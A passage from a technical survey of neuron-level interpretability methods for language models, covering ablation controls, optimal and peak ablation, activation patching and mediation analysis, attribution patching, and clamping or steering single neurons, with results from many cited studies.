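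Yavuz's result covers one small model and one type of question. The replacement values all came from other questions about capitals in the same format, so the neurons may well carry information that those questions share, such as the fact that the prompt is multiple-choice. Testing this would require replacement values from other kinds of text.

### Random neurons and matched content

A random-neuron control tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than an arbitrary set of the same size, but not what they contribute. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of those in its model, as important for grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for random neurons. The paper describes this as strong evidence that the neurons play a crucial role in encoding grammatical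 information. That conclusion is too strong, because removing a constant signal that the model needs for all text could also change the predicted word and its category.

A content-matched control replaces the same neurons' values with those they take on inputs that differ only in the content of interest. If the output stays the same, the result does not support the claim that the neurons carry that content. If the output changes, variation in the neurons' values affects it, though disruption may cause part of the change. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, values from unrelated questions did lower the margin substantially. He recommends reporting both controls.

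Another useful comparison is to ablate neurons that were important for a different task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They selected neurons separately from larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects, then kept the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

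Zeroing a task's own set of larger components generally hurt accuracy more than zeroing a random set. But compared with zeroing another task's set, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more with one method of estimating effects, and 5.4 points more with a second. For neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the neurons did contribute something particular to their task. The conclusions also held with mean ablation. For one task, however, zeroing its own neurons left its accuracy unchanged.

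The choice of replacement value does not always matter as much as it did for Yavuz. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and ablated them with zeros, averages, and values from altered inputs. In every domain and with all three methods, ablating the domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating those of other domains. With values from altered inputs, ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on the rest.

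The replacement value can also change the result for random units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven transformers on 67 points of English grammar. Their units were coordinates of the residual stream, and they ablated the 1% that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Setting them to a mean lowered it by 7.88 points, compared with 5.82 for random units, so the difference shrank from about six points to two. Unlike in standard mean ablation, the mean was a single number calculated over all units in all layers, so many units received a value that had little to do with their own normal activation.

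Researchers also need more than one random set. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared each of its edits with five random interventions of the same size. In one setting, four of the five random interventions did at least as well as the selected edit, which left one repetition loop in 48 generated texts. The paper therefore does not claim that the selected neurons are special in that setting. Yavuz used one random set per question, whereas Lakretz and colleagues used 1,000.

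### Values outside the normal range

Arora and colleagues are concerned that later layers may respond abnormally when neurons are set to zero. This concern is especially serious for a neuron whose activation is always near 2.5. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two causes of damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict what other neurons convey. A measure of a neuron's contribution should include the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible.

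Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose setting a neuron to its most common activation. They suggest that a neuron has a default activation and departs from it when the text contains something relevant. In peak ablation, the researcher sorts a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and sets the neuron to the midpoint of the fullest bin. For the made-up neuron with activations of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, that value is about 2.

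Pochinkov and colleagues tested the method on units inside attention heads, not MLP neurons. They ablated randomly chosen units and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral 7B, which normally predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time, ablating half of the units left these accuracies:

| Ablation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3 |
| Mean | 49.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 |
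| Resampling, from three kinds of random or generated text | 17.9 to 27.0 |

The advantage of peak ablation is small, and it disappeared in some settings. When 90% of the units were ablated in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation. Most of the units had activations centred on zero, so the methods often set them to similar values. Peak ablation should make more difference for neurons like those in Yavuz's study.

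Li and Janson instead search for the constant that does the least damage. If L measures how far the altered model's output is from the normal output, the optimal value is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with N = a, normal output) over the prompts

No ablation that ignores the input can do less damage on average than setting the neuron to a*. Zero and mean ablation each set the neuron to a constant, and a* is by definition at least as good as any constant. Resampling sets it to a random value that is independent of the prompt, so its average damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than a*. Setting the neuron to a* already removes all the information it carried about the input, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

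The researchers found a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of the damage the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing. The test did not cover single neurons, for which the proportions may differ.

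The best constant depends on the prompts and on the measure of damage. For the made-up neuron, it is 3 if L is the squared change in the margin and 2 if L is the absolute change. A low score does not mean that the model can do without the neuron's output. The neurons in Yavuz's study would probably score close to zero because a constant can replace them almost perfectly, but the model still depends on that constant. Optimal ablation is better for testing claims about the information a neuron carries. Zero ablation is still useful, but only for testing whether the model depends on the neuron's output at all.

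Each neuron can have a normal value while the combination of values is abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple geometric argument. Suppose that the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius r around the origin. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Resampling one neuron while the others keep their values therefore tends to produce unnatural combinations eventually.

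Unnatural states are only sometimes a problem. Grant and colleagues call such a state harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. Whether it is a problem also depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the outputs of three ReLU units sum to more than zero. One unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) from four activations and outputs zero on every normal input of either class. The researchers take a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and add the average difference between the classes, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network assigns the input to class A. This result comes from a unit that plays no part in normal decisions,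 even though the experiment appears to confirm that the average difference makes the network assign inputs to class A.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to methods that learn which direction in the activations to overwrite. The penalty keeps the altered state close to the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departure from normal states without making the intervention less accurate. The penalty does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

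Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such a method by building hidden pathways into four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts. After each intervention, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see whether the result had depended on them. The interventions overwrote the residual stream at one token, so they were broader than ablating a neuron.

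Measuring the distance from the altered state to the nearest normal state did not help identify the successes that relied on a planted pathway, and in a task about "he" and "she" it did worse than guessing. A better test holds all later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the margin disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing, on pathways that pushed neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

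In the unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of the successful standard interventions. This is some evidence that such interventions rarely work by driving later neurons to abnormal values. It is very little evidence about whether they work through unusual combinations of normal values, because the test caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which Liu and Chen had planted such a pathway.

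## Giving a neuron its value from another input (patching)

Ablation can show that an output depends on a neuron without showing what the neuron contributes. Patching helps identify which neurons are responsible for the difference between a model's outputs on two particular inputs. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a neuron's value with the value it takes on the other, and measures how much the output changes. Constant signals like those in Yavuz's study have little effect on this measurement because their values are nearly the same on both inputs.

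### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the reasoning behind patching from medical statistics. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, and mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through it from the rest of the drug's effect. In a language model, a change of prompt corresponds to the drug, a neuron to the aspirin, and the output to the disease.

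Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The margin of "he" over "she" is the natural logarithm of this ratio, so it rises from about −2.0 to 2.6.

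Let y be the ratio, and let N(nurse) and N(man) be a neuron's values on the two prompts. The three effects are:

- Total effect: y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- Natural direct effect: y(man | do(N = N(nurse))) / y(nurse) − 1
- Natural indirect effect: y(nurse | do(N = N(man))) / y(nurse) − 1

To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but keeps the neuron at its old value, so the change can reach the output only by other routes. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the prompt the same and changes only the neuron. For example, if patching a neuron raised the ratio on the "nurse" prompt from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5. "Natural" means that the neuron receives a value it takes on one of the prompts, rather than a constant the researcher picks.

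### Sparse effects in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The neurons they studied were coordinates of the hidden state at the profession word, including its initial vector (the embedding), rather than MLP neurons. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

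In GPT-2 small, patching a selected 4% of the neurons changed the ratio as much as patching all of them. However, 57% of the selected neurons were in the embedding and the first hidden layer. Overwriting the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word. The concentration in these layers therefore partly reflects where the word enters the model, which makes it weaker evidence that a few neurons specialise in gender.

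Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the neurons' separate effects with the effect of patching them all together.

| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

They conclude that neurons work synergistically, each amplifying the effects of others. Much of the gap may instead come from measuring a ratio, because changes that add to the margin multiply the ratio. Suppose that 100 neurons each add 0.047 to the margin, whatever the others do. Each one alone raises the ratio by 4.8%, so the separate effects sum to 4.8. Together they add 4.7 to the margin, which multiplies the ratio by about 110 and gives a joint effect of 109. These figures are close to those for GPT-2 small, even though the neurons in this example don't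 interact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits.

Adding up effects across layers may also count one change several times. Vig and colleagues found that a coordinate's effect often continues at the same coordinate of the next layer, probably because the residual stream carries the value forward.

### Patching in both directions

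Direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect. They do so trivially for all the neurons together, because patching every coordinate leaves no other route: the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is the total. For a single mediator, one can split the change in the ratio into two parts:

y(man) − y(nurse) = [y(man) − y(man | do(N = N(nurse)))] + [y(man | do(N = N(nurse))) − y(nurse)]

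The last bracket is the direct effect before division by y(nurse). The other bracket measures what the neuron's change contributes when the prompt is already "man", whereas the indirect effect measures what it contributes when the prompt is still "nurse". If the two contributions are equal, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. Vig and colleagues tested this on attention heads and found approximate equality. A line fitted to the two quantities had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78.

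The two contributions correspond to two directions of patching. Here, "man" is the clean prompt, whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and "nurse" is the corrupted one. Restoring (or denoising) writes clean values into the corrupted run, while corrupting (or noising) writes corrupted values into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, restoring tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

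The answers can differ when neurons interact. Suppose neuron A, neuron B and the output are all 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Rule for the output | Change when A alone is restored | Change when A alone is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both A and B are 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 if A or B is 1 | +1 | 0 |

A is necessary but not sufficient under the "both" rule, and sufficient but not necessary under the "or" rule, where B can replace it. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss A under one of these rules.

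### The choice of corruption and measure

The result of patching also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two common methods on attention heads and MLP blocks. One replaces a key phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the phrase's embeddings, as in causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model stores facts. When GPT-2 XL completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

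Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. They tested this on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to, and on normal prompts their attention to the correct name averages 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the heads showed the same pattern with the names switched. With noise, their attention was split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that influence where they attend recovered the whole margin after replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise.

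That score is a common way to express the effect of patching:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

Zhang and Nanda prefer the margin to the probability of the correct answer because the probability can hide components that work against that answer. On the name task, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching could lower that by at most 0.03, so a harmful head barely changed the probability, but its effect was visible in the margin. The choice of measure also affects which tokens seem important. In their tests on facts with replaced words, the last token of the subject had 4.3 times the effect of its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.2 times when measured by the margin.

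Even with a good measure, patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer when the second mention of "John" was changed, but almost every method found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were changed instead. A neuron with no effect in one comparison may therefore matter in another, even for the same task.

### The neuron that promotes "an"

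Participants in a 48-hour hackathon used patching to find a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes "an". Their clean prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gives "an" a 64% probability of coming next, but prefers "a" when "lemon" replaces "apple". They ran the model on the lemon prompt and restored one block at a time to its value on the apple prompt. This drew their attention to the MLP block in layer 31, whose neurons they then restored one by one. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference between the two prompts in the margin between "an" and "a". Restoring the whole block recovered 49%, so the effects of its other neurons roughly cancelled out.

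This result came from one pair of prompts, so the team then observed the neuron over about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher its activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's write vector also points strongly in the direction that raises the logit of "an", which explains how the neuron affects the prediction.

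The correlation indicates that the neuron's connection with "an" extends well beyond fruit trees, but a neuron with no influence could have produced the same curve. Patching shows that the neuron's change in value accounts for half of the shift in margin on one pair of prompts. Neither result shows that the model always relies on this neuron for "an", and other neurons also have write vectors that promote the token.

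Write vectors alone were a less reliable guide. The team also chose a neuron because its write vector promotes "though" (it promotes "however" as well), but the neuron's activation had a much noisier relation to predictions of "though".

### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

The formula for a neuron's direct contribution to the margin, aᵢ × (wᵢ · d) / s, treats the scale factor s as a constant, but s grows with the size of the residual stream, so a neuron can also affect the output by changing s. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons that affect the output mainly in this way. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary.

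Stolfo and colleagues examined the last MLP block, where no later block can complicate the comparison. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. They did this in two ways:

- Total effect: the model recomputes s after the ablation.
- Direct effect: s stays at its value from the normal run.

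This analysis uses mean ablation. It treats the neuron as the cause and the scale factor as the mediator, whereas Vig and colleagues treat the neuron as the mediator of a changed prompt's effect.

In GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects of 100 random neurons did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total.

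This follows from the weights. GPT-2 small's output matrix turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons have large write vectors that lie almost entirely in those directions. When such a neuron is strongly active, it makes the residual stream longer, which increases s and moves all the logits closer together without changing their order. If s rises by 25%, a margin of 2 between two logits falls to 1.6, and the favoured answer goes from being 7.4 times as probable as its rival to about 5 times as probable.

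One of these neurons restrains the model's confidence in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. The model normally becomes very confident during the copy. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first half of the text, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became even more confident. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

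Judging these neurons by their write vectors' effect on the logits would make them seem unimportant. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B.

Predicting a neuron's effect from its write vector can also get the direction wrong. The same study describes a neuron in Pythia 410M that lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. It moves the predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text, not further away as one would expect, because the model on average favours common tokens even more than their frequency warrants.

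### Estimating the effect of patching with gradients

Patching every neuron separately takes one run per neuron for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a run on each prompt and one computation of gradients:

estimated effect = (N(original) − N(alternative)) × ∂M/∂N

A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and the margin is sensitive to that activation (the gradient ∂M/∂N is large).

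The estimate assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose that a later neuron adds ReLU(N − 3) to the margin, and that N is 0 on one prompt and 5 on the other. Patching N changes the margin by 2. But the gradient is zero at N = 0 and one at N = 5, so the estimate is 0 or 5, depending on which prompt's gradient is used. The method can therefore miss a neuron's effect or exaggerate it, especially when a patch moves the input of a later nonlinearity across a threshold. It is most useful for choosing candidate neurons, which researchers can then test with real interventions.

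### Subject-verb agreement

Researchers extended mediation analysis to grammar early on. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied it to subject-verb agreement. They found that models used two distinct mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence, and relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. Larger models did not always have a stronger preference for the correct verb form.

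*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) extended the analysis to several languages. In models that predict the next token, some neurons were sensitive to agreement in more than one language. Two patterns of effects across the layers appeared regardless of the language or the type of model. The effects were about as sparse in multilingual models as in monolingual ones.

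Shared neurons do not by themselves show that a model computes agreement the same way in both languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, came closer to showing this for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. Patching identified the same attention head as the most important in both languages. The head's output for singular subjects differs from its output for plural subjects mainly along one direction. When they added the English plural direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs.

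A neuron in the MLP block of the same layer takes this signal as input. With a plural subject, its activation is positive and it promotes words such as "are" and "were". With a singular subject, its activation is negative, so its write vector is subtracted, which promotes "is" and "has". Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the neuron by its direct contribution to the margin, not by patching that neuron on its own. The evidence for its role therefore comes from its weights and activations, together with interventions on the head that feeds it.

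In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) patched individual MLP neurons in Pythia-1B, using pairs of prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They ranked neurons with a variant of the gradient method that makes the estimates less noisy by treating each nonlinearity as linear when computing the gradient. Like Yavuz's estimate, their score can favour neurons with large constant activations, but they also tested their candidates by intervention.

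The circuit they arrived at has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's number to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there. Yao and colleagues scored it in two ways. Let M be the normal margin of the correct verb and M′ the margin of the same verb when the subject has the other number:

- Necessity = (M − M after mean ablation) / M
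- Sufficiency = (M − M after patching from the other prompt) / (M − M′)

On 192 test pairs, M was 3.48 and M′ was −3.48.

| Components | Margin after mean ablation | Necessity | Margin after patching | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| All neurons in the relevant blocks, and the head | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |

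The 18 neurons and the head do nearly as well as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons, but much of the effect comes from the head, since patching it alone already scores 68%. Tests at the subject's position without the head give better evidence for the neurons. After 18,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, about 21 neurons there were enough to score at least 50% on both measures.

Signals that are the same for both inputs cannot contribute to the patching score. The activations of the neurons at the subject do vary with the noun's number. They are high for plural nouns, but for singular nouns they are about the same as for words that are not nouns. The circuit also worked on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. Yao and colleagues chose some of the candidate neurons by hand and do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism.

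They also followed the model through training. It had learned agreement by step 2,000, but the neurons it used for agreement kept changing. An estimated 42 neurons at the subject were needed to score 50% at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The set at step 50,000 included 20 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000. Over the same period, control passed from two attention heads to a different one. A circuit found in a finished model may therefore differ from the one the model used when it first learned the task.

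### Patching across 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used patching to compare tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons (1,311 to 2,523 per model). Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

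The researchers then tested the neurons by actually patching them. They took the neurons selected on one task, ran the model on a different task, and gave those neurons the values they had on the alternative version of the new problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they did not.

| Domain in which the neurons were selected | Fall on other tasks in the domain (%) | Fall on tasks in other domains (%) |
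|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The neurons were selected on one task and tested on another, so the result cannot come from neurons that only fit the problems used to select them. Shared vocabulary is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. A difference between domains also remained after controlling for prompt similarity.

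Patching may lower accuracy without impairing the model's ability, because the patched values come from a problem with a different correct answer and the neurons may convey part of that problem. The researchers also selected neurons by their estimated effects at the last token before the answer. Some of these neurons may help produce a certain kind of answer, such as a number or a verb form, without taking part in the reasoning that leads to it.

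## Holding a neuron at a chosen value (clamping)

In clamping, the researcher sets a neuron to a chosen value, which can be far larger than any the neuron reaches on ordinary text. Patching instead uses a value that the neuron takes on some other input. Researchers often keep the neuron clamped while the model writes whole sentences, so they can look for effects on topic, tone or grammar as well as on a margin.

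### Setting, adding and scaling

Researchers can change a neuron's activation in three ways. Each adds a multiple of the neuron's write vector w to the residual stream. In the table, a is the neuron's normal activation at the current token.

| Operation | New activation | Vector added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Setting to c | c | (c − a)w |
| Adding Δ | a + Δ | Δw |
| Scaling by β | βa | (β − 1)aw |

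Setting a neuron's activation to a fixed value makes it the same at every token, whatever the text. Adding a constant shifts every activation by the same amount, so the neuron still varies with the text. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), a study of investment bias, adds one constant to one neuron at every token of the prompt and the reply. Scaling multiplies the activation, so it leaves zeros unchanged and has the largest effect where the neuron is already strongly active. For example, researchers have doubled the activations of neurons linked to particular facts.

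The neuron's input weights do not appear in Δw, so the result of adding a constant depends only on the write vector, the constant and the rest of the network. The result would be the same if the neuron never activated on ordinary text. Setting a neuron to a very large c has almost the same effect as adding c, because a is tiny by comparison.

Write vectors differ in length, so an activation of 50 may be a large push for one neuron and a small one for another. The push is better measured by the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream, g = |Δ|‖w‖ / ‖r‖, where Δ is the change in activation, w is the write vector and r is the residual stream. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, notes that most write vectors are nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, so by Pythagoras' theorem a push makes the stream about √(1 + g²) times as long. The next layer rescales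 the stream to a standard size, which shrinks the original content to about 1/√(1 + g²) of its former size. The added vector's length is then about g/√(1 + g²) of the rescaled stream's length.

| Push (g) | Original content after rescaling | Share of the write vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Before any push, the write vector's share was close to zero for most neurons Liu examined, including those selected for their influence. Some switches in behaviour needed a push of about 0.3. One neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the output from English to Chinese, and one in Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply instead of add. The output broke down into repetition or scrambled text at pushes of about 1.4 to 1.7 in the Qwen and Llama families, but at only 0.31 in Gemma.

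### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example of clamping comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained a recurrent network, a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they trained classifiers on the network's final state after each review, they found that one unit closely tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the model's information about sentiment.

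Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews included "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1 and "A waste of time and money" with it at −1. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

The evidence is a short list of random samples, with no success rate and no comparison with other units. The clamped values are not far from natural ones, because an LSTM unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, but holding the unit at its limit for an entire review is less natural. The generated text also reinforces the effect, because once the network has written a complaint, it is more likely to write another.

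In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim that one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment. They trained new classifiers on the network's final state, with and without that unit.

| Reviews | All units (%) | Without the sentiment unit (%) | Sentiment unit only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
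| Short film reviews (MR) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and accuracy on the first dataset rose slightly. On that dataset, classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment unit alone. The other units therefore contain plenty of information about sentiment, contrary to what Radford and colleagues suggested.

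This is consistent with the clamping result, because a unit can push a review towards praise even if many other units carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input but left the language model unaltered, so their test does not show whether the unit is necessary when the model generates text. Testing that would require ablating the unit during generation.

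### Tense, number and gender in translation

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often clamping worked. They used LSTM networks that translate United Nations documents from English, and their neurons were coordinates of the hidden state that the network computes for each English word. They first ranked the neurons by how well each one predicted a property of the matching word in the translation, such as its tense. They then set the top neurons at that English word to

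α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activations for two classes, such as past and present. At β = 0 the value is the first average, at β = −1 it is the second, and other settings give values between or beyond them. A trial succeeded if the matching word in the translation had the desired property. The best results for English to Spanish were:

| Property changed | Neurons set | Success rate (%) |
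|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67 |
| Present to past | 1 | 49 |
| Number | 5 | 37 |
| Gender | 5 | 21 |

Clamping the tense neuron removed the original tense more reliably than it produced a new one. When Bau and colleagues tried to change present to past, only 8% of the words stayed in the present, but 42% no longer matched any word with a tense. At the best success rate for tense, the translations lost about 2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The researchers suspect that number and gender are harder to control because the network spreads them over more neurons.

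In their examples, some of the settings were far from normal. Changing a verb to the present tense required a value of −20 in French and −50 in Chinese, although an LSTM unit cannot go below −1 without intervention. Values inside the possible range could also ruin a translation. At 0.125, the Spanish translation of "The interested parties" became a correct singular, "La parte interesada", but at 0.5 it became "Gran útil", which is singular but meaningless.

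### Pushing every neuron in a model

Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports a far larger experiment from October 2026, in which each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in the open model Qwen3-8B was pushed up and then down, one at a time, and the model was asked "Who are you?" The unaltered model gives its name and its developer. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For instance, with one neuron pushed up, it replied "I am a smallpox virus."

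Each push started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. If the reply was incoherent, the creators tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times that length and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. They generated 1,891,603 replies in total. Since each push had at most three retries, this total implies that at least 38% of the pushes produced incoherent text at the starting strength.

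The smallpox reply shows only that adding a large amount of this write vector at this layer is enough to make the later layers produce such a claim. At its normal values, the neuron may have nothing to do with smallpox or the model's identity. A push of 1.25 makes the write vector outweigh everything else in the residual stream, whereas the neuron's normal contribution is usually close to zero.

A push of the same size in a random direction might also sometimes produce a persona. The library lists no such comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 34,220 claims depend on the particular write vector. An AI model assigned the labels, and no human has checked them. However, the clearest personas were fairly stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing when the creators reran them with the prompts grouped in three different ways.

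An effect found with one prompt may also change with another. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tried four neurons from a different online catalogue to make a chatbot character guarded but warm, and none worked. The "Partner" neuron, for example, mostly inserted words such as "partner".

### Neurons linked to fabricated citations

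Scaling preserves more of a neuron's normal behaviour than clamping does, because the size of the change depends on how active the neuron already is. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) scaled neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which often invents details when asked for academic references. For each field of a reference, they trained a classifier to predict errors from the sizes of the neurons' contributions. They kept the neurons that the classifier consistently selected and whose larger contributions were associated with more errors. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of 1.77 million.

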